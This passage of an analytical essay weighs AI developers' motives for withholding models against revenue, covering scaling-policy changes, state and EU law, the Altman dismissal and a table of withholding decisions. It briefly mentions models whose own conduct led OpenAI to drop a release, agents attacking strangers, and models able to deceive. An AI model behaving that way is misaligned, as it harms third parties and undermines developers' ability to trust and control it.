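- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can contain the risk. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

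Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. As Amodei said in November, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also changed its commitment to future protection against leading state hackers, RAND's fourth security level, into a recommendation for the whole industry, but kept its existing safeguards.

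Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first, but came to think it was better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to admit that it had reached a dangerous level of capability, because reaching one could trigger a pause. OpenAI had the opposite incentive under its old contract with Microsoft, since declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations.

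Others were harsher: thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. They have a point about enforcement, since no outsider could make Anthropic pause and its board could change the policy. In the condition, p was therefore close to zero and W was the damage from bad publicity. Anthropic took that damage in February, when it openly revised the promise before a competitor forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

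In April Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises don't cover. That wording remains in the July 2026 edition, but a promise to consider pausing doesn't oblige the company to pause. No firm promise required the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November, so the delay is better evidence of the company's motives than a pause under the old policy would have been.

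### What the statutes require

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted policies like Anthropic's, and note that legislators based new laws on these policies. Most duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train models with over 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased weights and handle the risks of using models internally. They must also report serious incidents to the state.

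New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subject. A company that operates across the country may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's law everywhere.

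The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models adequately against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it follows the law.

| Law | Duty to secure weights | Can it stop a release? | Highest fine |
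|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code | Adequate protection against theft | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a security plan and follow it | Only if the developer's own plan rules it out | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Only if the developer's own plan rules it out | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

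None of these laws requires a developer to keep its weights private in all cases. The security duties require developers to protect weights from theft, but developers may still publish them. Under the European Code, the duty to secure a model's weights ends when the developer makes them public.

Europe comes closest to requiring closed models. Companies that sign the Code agree not to release a model unless they judge its serious risks acceptable, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model. These rules affect open-weight releases most, because users can remove the safeguards that might make a hosted version acceptable. A company could also block European users from a hosted model and sell it elsewhere, but it can't reliably keep Europeans from downloading published weights.

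The American laws mainly require developers to disclose information and follow plans they write themselves. The laws can make a voluntary promise enforceable, but this gives developers a reason to promise less. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has published a separate document to meet its statutory duties, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically violate the law.

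The fines differ greatly in effect. If a model earned $500 million a month, a $1 million fine would cost the developer about an hour and a half of sales. A company with worldwide revenue of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion under the European rule. A small fine may still matter if the publicity drives away customers or the violation helps victims in a later lawsuit. But a developer motivated only by money would take the European rule much more seriously, provided it expected the Commission to enforce it.

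### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, such as the reviews in Trump's June order. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

The signatories still have reasons to comply, because the same administration awards federal contracts and has shown that it can shut off a model through export control. Its displeasure could cost a company far more than a California fine. But a president who enforces the accord this way can also ignore violations by companies he likes, so it may restrain his critics more than his friends. None of the accord's measures would by itself keep a model closed. An outside auditor could make a careless release riskier for the company by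 publishing an objection, but the company could easily ignore a private one.

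## How strong these motives are beside money

Developers do give up money for other reasons, but usually only for weeks or months, and usually while they have something else to sell. Interviews are weaker evidence of this than decisions to turn customers away, because a developer loses no revenue by giving an opinion. When a developer drops a restriction because it has become too expensive, the decision shows roughly how much money it would give up for its other motives.

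### What researchers expect companies to do

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at a leading AI company and four had left one. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would sell models that can speed up AI research or keep them for their own use. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government intervention.

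Field and colleagues counted how many interviews contained each argument:

| Argument | Interviews, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Keep internal: competitive advantage | 12 |
| Keep internal: limited computing power | 10 |
| Keep internal: security, or fear of the capability spreading | 6 |
| Release: financial pressure | 10 |
| Release: government intervention | 7 |
| Release: business model and culture | 6 |
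| Release: outside customers can find more valuable uses | 4 |
| Release: secrets will leak anyway | 3 |

The main arguments both for and against holding a model back are commercial. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which is a reason for a developer to keep its chips for its own research. A start-up founder answered that "holding a model back is expensive", because developers need to raise billions every year and must show investors growing revenue.

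The interview counts don't show that competitive advantage is twice as strong a motive as security, because an interview counts once whether the participant thought an argument decisive or mentioned it in passing. Suppose that twelve researchers each think secrecy is worth $1 billion to a company in competitive advantage, while six each think it is worth $5 billion in harm avoided. Competitive advantage would get twice as many mentions, but its estimates would total $12 billion, against $30 billion for harm avoided.

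The sample is also small and wasn't random, and one author alone devised the categories. Even in a random sample of 25 researchers, 12 mentions would be compatible with about 30% to 67% of all researchers holding the view, and six with about 11% to 43%. The remark that illustrates the security category is about a company that withholds a model because selling it is uneconomic and invites distillation, so that category isn't purely about safety.

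Participants were also predicting what companies would do with a future kind of model, and few can have taken part in such a decision. A founder's wish to be in charge isn't among the common arguments, but researchers may know little about a founder's motives, and this one is awkward to mention about one's employer. The interviews do show that insiders readily think of commercial reasons for secrecy.

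### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

A company's account of its motives can change with the audience. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", and that using AI to build its own successors had to be pursued "very carefully, if at all". About six weeks later Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build its own successors. On his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over its own improvement, and it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

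The prospectus is probably the better guide to the business plan, because investors can sue over false statements in it. It is a poor guide to how worried the company is. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* counts about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, but lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect a company from its shareholders, whether or not those risks worry anyone in charge.

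### Decisions that cost money

The next table lists the main cases in which a developer withheld a model, a function or a use from people who would probably have paid for it, and one training delay that will postpone sales.

| Decision | How long | Likely motive | Who imposed it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google keeps LaMDA from the public, apart from a small trial | May 2021 to March 2023 | Fear of embarrassment, protecting search advertising | Google | ChatGPT's success |
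| Anthropic holds back the first Claude | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Avoiding a race | Anthropic | OpenAI started the race with ChatGPT |
| Anthropic stops selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership | From September 2025 | National security, perhaps distillation | Anthropic | No end announced |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon two uses of Claude | From early 2026 | Principle, doubts about reliability | Anthropic | Still in dispute |
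| Mythos Preview goes only to chosen organisations | About two months, from April 2026 | Fear of misuse, perhaps scarce chips | Anthropic | Better safeguards |
| Fable 5 goes offline | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Obeying an order | Commerce Department | The department lifted the order |
| GPT-5.6 goes only to chosen partners | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | Pressure from officials | OpenAI, at their request | General release |
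| GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks | From September 2026 | Fear of misuse and of blame | OpenAI | No end date given |
| OpenAI drops the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 2026 | The model's own conduct | OpenAI | No new date given |
| Gemini 4 Argon goes only to a restricted group | From 30 September 2026 | Safety concerns | Google | Still under evaluation in late October |
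| Anthropic holds back some finished models | Disclosed November 2026 | Fear of misuse | Anthropic | No end date given |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Time for safety work | Anthropic | Depends on that work |

A competitor ended both of the restrictions that began before 2023. The restrictions that began in 2026 and have already ended were all short. Those that may last longer mostly cover one function, one group of customers or one model among several, so the company can keep selling the rest. Anthropic had no older commercial product to sell in 2022, when it gave up the chance to launch its first one before anyone else had a popular chatbot.

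A sacrifice's share of a company's revenue matters more than its dollar amount. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Today. If the ban on Chinese-owned customers cost $200 million a year, a figure within the range the company expected, that was over 4% of its revenue. The ban is some of the better evidence that a developer will give up revenue for reasons other than profit, though it received far less attention than Mythos.

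The Pentagon dispute allows a rare comparison between two companies under similar pressure. Mint's *How Amodei's stubbornness may become a liability for Anthropic* contrasts Amodei, who stood firm, with Altman, who was willing to bend. Both companies wanted government business, so their leaders' values probably explain some of the difference. But Anthropic's refusal also attracted customers. Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* reports that Claude reached first place in the App Store and that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%. Anthropic could hardly have counted on this, and nobody has published a figure for its overall gain or loss.

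The table leaves out cases in which money outweighed fear, which makes the other motives look stronger. A company that feared a model but released it on schedule anyway had no reason to say so, and outsiders rarely find out. The table therefore shows that other motives sometimes outweigh money, but not how often.

### What six weeks are worth

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in the summer of 2026. At that rate, six weeks bring in

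$65 billion × 6/52 = $7.5 billion

Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which thezvi takes from a Bloomberg report, works out at about $67 billion a year, so the estimate is reasonable. A company doesn't lose all of this when it withholds a model for six weeks, because customers keep paying for the models already on sale. If the new one would have added 10% to revenue, the delay forgoes about $0.75 billion. The 10% is a guess, and the answer moves in proportion to it:

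| Revenue the withheld model would have added | Forgone in six weeks |
|---|---|
| 2% | $0.15 billion |
| 10% | $0.75 billion |
| 30% | $2.25 billion |

These figures are revenue and not profit. Serving the extra customers would have used chips that the company can put to other work during the delay, so the true cost of the six weeks is lower. (In the case of Anthropic's delay to training, the loss would come later, when the model would otherwise have gone on sale.)

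The larger cost may come after the delay. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% between the second and third quarters, or about 19% every six weeks. If new models caused all of that growth, and a delay set it back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower at every later date than without the delay. On $65 billion of revenue, that is around $10 billion over a year, more than ten times the first estimate. This is close to a worst case, since growth also comes from new customers discovering old models, and a company can catch up after a delay.

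But customers who leave may not come back. Business Today reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract. If those two still provided the same share and one left for a year, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in revenue.

Anthropic's actual results give mixed evidence on how much revenue withholding a model costs. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion and implies about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most customers. Withholding its best model evidently didn't stop the company from growing, though it might have grown faster otherwise. Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which thezvi blames largely on Anthropic's models having slipped relative to its competitors'.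 A developer can withhold a model and still grow while its other products lead the market, but it may lose a lot of revenue by doing so once they don't.

Shareholders may worry more about Anthropic's valuation than about six weeks of lost sales. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) says that some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after seeing some of its finances. If a delay lowered a $1.5 trillion valuation by just 0.1%, shareholders would lose $1.5 billion, twice the central estimate of forgone revenue. But the shares rose when Anthropic announced its delay.

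### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known conflict between money and a mission was over a chief executive rather than a model. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. One former director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. On paper the board had all the power it needed, with no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make a profit.

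Over the following days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The employees had a lot of money at stake. Many were waiting to sell shares to outside investors in a deal that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion in the previous year's sale. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that while Altman was out, investors were withdrawing from such deals and considering valuing the shares at zero. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier price could expect about $2.8 million if the sale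 went ahead, and possibly nothing if the company collapsed.

Microsoft had leverage of its own because OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's machines. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

### How a company drifts from its mission

The chapter explains these events with a theory from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They use the term "amoral drift" to describe how public companies lose their social commitments over time, even when many shareholders care about them. Suppose a bidder wants to take over a clean company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute. The bidder offers a shareholder with 100 shares $10 a share above the market price, a gain of $1,000. She would pay $5,000 to prevent the pollution, but her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so refusing is worth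 50 cents to her and she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and a board that wants to avoid a takeover starts polluting before any bidder appears.

OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their boards to resist shareholders. But they also paid their staff and their suppliers of computing power partly in shares, because a young company has little else to offer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". Employees who only draw a salary tend to prefer a stable company, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails, while employees with shares gain if it pays off. Unlike a small shareholder, skilled staff and a cloud provider can also cripple the company by leaving, and the boards' protection against investors' votes did not cover that threat.

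The chapter suggests granting staff more shares when the company meets safety targets. It concedes that safety is hard to measure, and that a researcher whose shares vest in three years has little reason to care about a danger that is ten years away.

### Did OpenAI's staff act for the money?

The chapter "can only speculate" about what drove events, and the employees had other reasons to sign. The board had told them very little about why it had dismissed Altman, a popular leader. Many may have been loyal to him or angry at the directors, and refusing took courage once most colleagues had signed. Belief in the mission could also have led employees to sign, since anyone who thought OpenAI would develop AI more responsibly than its competitors had good reason to stop it from collapsing.

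Almost everybody signed, and new employees had few shares they could sell, so the coming share sale can't have been every signatory's main reason. Microsoft's chief technology officer had also said publicly that the company would match their pay. That meant they would lose little pay by carrying out the threat, but it didn't promise them the same chance of getting rich as OpenAI shares did.

Better evidence would compare employees who had a lot to sell with similar colleagues who had little. If the first group signed earlier, or argued harder for a deal with the board, we could put more weight on money, but nobody has published such a comparison. The letter's demand for Altman's return doesn't separate the motives either. Employees who cared only about money would have accepted any settlement that saved the share sale, but they also had reason to demand his return, because it was the quickest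 way to reassure investors.

Money therefore probably contributed to the revolt, but it is unclear how much. The board had full legal authority but couldn't exercise it when the staff and the main supplier both opposed it. A board that tried to withhold a valuable model for years might meet the same opposition, though this board had not publicly linked the dismissal to any model.

Anthropic is a partial test of the theory. The chapter predicted that it would drift too, and it has since dropped its general promise to pause. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company worth $1 trillion that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that appoints most of the board, a formal power that OpenAI's staff never had. But their special votes depend almost entirely on shares they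 have pledged to charity, and people who plan to give their shares away gain less personally from a high price. The theory also doesn't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon or delayed its own training.

Individual employees also act against their financial interest. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits him with helping make such worries mainstream. His resignation alone doesn't show how much most employees would give up.

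### Why it costs more to hold back alone

A developer that withholds a model while its competitors release theirs loses customers to them, and the public soon gets the same capability anyway. It pays more and prevents less. The rule used earlier, under which a developer restricts when the harm it avoids, weighted by χ, exceeds the profit it gives up, makes the difference plain. The amounts here are invented:

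| | Profit given up by each developer | Harm avoided | χ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer waits six weeks | $3 billion | $1 billion | More than 3 |
| All leading developers wait six weeks | $0.75 billion | $6 billion | More than 0.125 |

To wait alone, the developer would have to care three times as much about a dollar of harm to strangers as about a dollar of its own losses. If everyone waits, it needs to care only an eighth as much about that harm as about its own losses. The same company could therefore refuse to wait alone but agree to wait if everyone did, so a refusal to act alone is weak evidence that a developer doesn't care about the harm.

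Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave roughly this reason for dropping the promise to pause. He told TIME that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts the logic but notes that the company was valued at around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it. The blog doesn't claim that one caused the other, and the dates couldn't show it, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steeply over those years that almost any policy change would have coincided with a higher valuation.

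In July 2026 employees in the industry published an open letter on slowing down, and Amodei links to it in his September essay where he sets out the goal of "pacing the frontier". Employees face the companies' problem on a smaller scale. If one resigns over the pace of research, he gives up his salary and perhaps his shares, and his employer hires a replacement. Someone who signs a joint letter gives up much less, and the letter is harder to ignore. The July letter also fits badly with the idea that staff with shares always press for speed, though signing it meant giving up far less than losing a share sale would.

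Amodei proposes three steps. The first, access for outside evaluators, is the only one Anthropic has committed to by itself. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The first step requires giving up some secrecy and staff time, whereas slowing down, which Amodei leaves to joint action, could cost billions.

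When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought researchers could do little with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He wants the time now because today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

Sceptics questioned Anthropic's motives for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race, had barely managed two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. An agreement to slow down can benefit the leader because it makes overtaking harder. By that logic, the companies behind Anthropic should have objected, yet Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support. Their support for the essay doesn't commit them to anything, however, and only Altman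 is reported to have made a specific promise, that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

A company that values its research lead would also give up less under Musk's version of restraint. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. They would lose sales but keep the advantage of using the models themselves. Withholding models only from the public would leave much of the danger in place, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

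Agreement among the companies wouldn't be enough. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need the government's help. Trump rejected the idea, Alberto writes, and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each side thus treats the other as a competitor that would keep developing AI.

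It is also hard to separate money from conviction. In his November essay, Amodei argues that a company can pull its competitors towards safer practices more strongly if it is ahead of them, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A developer that believes this will pursue revenue for the sake of its mission, and will look very much like one that only wants revenue until it faces a choice that would mean losing its lead.

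Anthropic's bills push it in the same direction. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi puts the company's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, and says it can't cancel most of them. That averages $45 to $64 billion a year, not far below everything the company was earning in the summer. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a six-week delay doesn't threaten it, but a two-year delay with flat revenue could.

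Even so, Anthropic did later slow down by itself, which thezvi had concluded from the prospectus it would not do. About five weeks after the filing, the company announced the six-week delay to its next model. The delay is short, but it is an exception to the argument that no developer can be the first to slow down.

### Ranking the motives

We can be highly confident that money is enough to explain why the leading developers keep possession of their weights, and that the other motives mostly push the same way. The motives compete when developers decide whether to withhold access, and their strength in that decision can be roughly ranked.

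A binding government order is the strongest of these motives, judging by how quickly Anthropic obeyed the one it received in June. This is a single case, but an order would work on almost any company because the penalties can exceed the revenue from sales. Threats are less reliable. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic, carried out the threat and still didn't get the two uses it wanted. Contracts are weaker still, since a partner such as Microsoft can be persuaded to waive its rights for a price.

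Money outweighs every voluntary motive when a restriction covers a company's main product and lasts long enough for competitors to take its customers. The table of decisions contains no clear exception since ChatGPT created a mass market. Anthropic's decision in 2022, before that market existed, fits this pattern poorly because the company held back its only product. Anthropic's finished models with no release date could become another exception if the company withholds them long enough for rivals to overtake the models it sells.

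Fear of misuse and fear of the model's own conduct rank next. It is fairly likely that they can outweigh billions of dollars for a few months, or the revenue from one dangerous function for longer. There isn't enough evidence to rank one above the other. Fear of the model's conduct stopped training as well as sales, but a company whose agents attack strangers also risks lawsuits, so money may have been part of the motive.

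The only good example of patriotism as a motive is one company's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which isn't enough to support much confidence. The ban may have cost more in proportion to revenue than a six-week delay, so patriotism could deserve a higher rank than it gets here.

The wish to be in charge is the hardest motive to compare with money because founders have found ways to satisfy it without turning money down. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share, according to Kahawatungu. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, complains that the company wants Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. Investors still bought $81 billion of its shares. If founder control had lowered the price of a $1 trillion company by 3%, shareholders would have lost $30 billion, but founders who together owned, say, 10% would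 have borne only $3 billion of that, and other shareholders the rest. This motive probably affects who runs a company more often than who may use a model. The laboratory evidence shows that the motive exists, but not how strong it is in founders.

Unenforceable promises and fear of embarrassment rank last among these motives, with moderate confidence. Google's caution lasted until a competitor's chatbot succeeded, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Google held LaMDA back for almost two years, longer than any other model in the table, but it was also protecting its advertising business.
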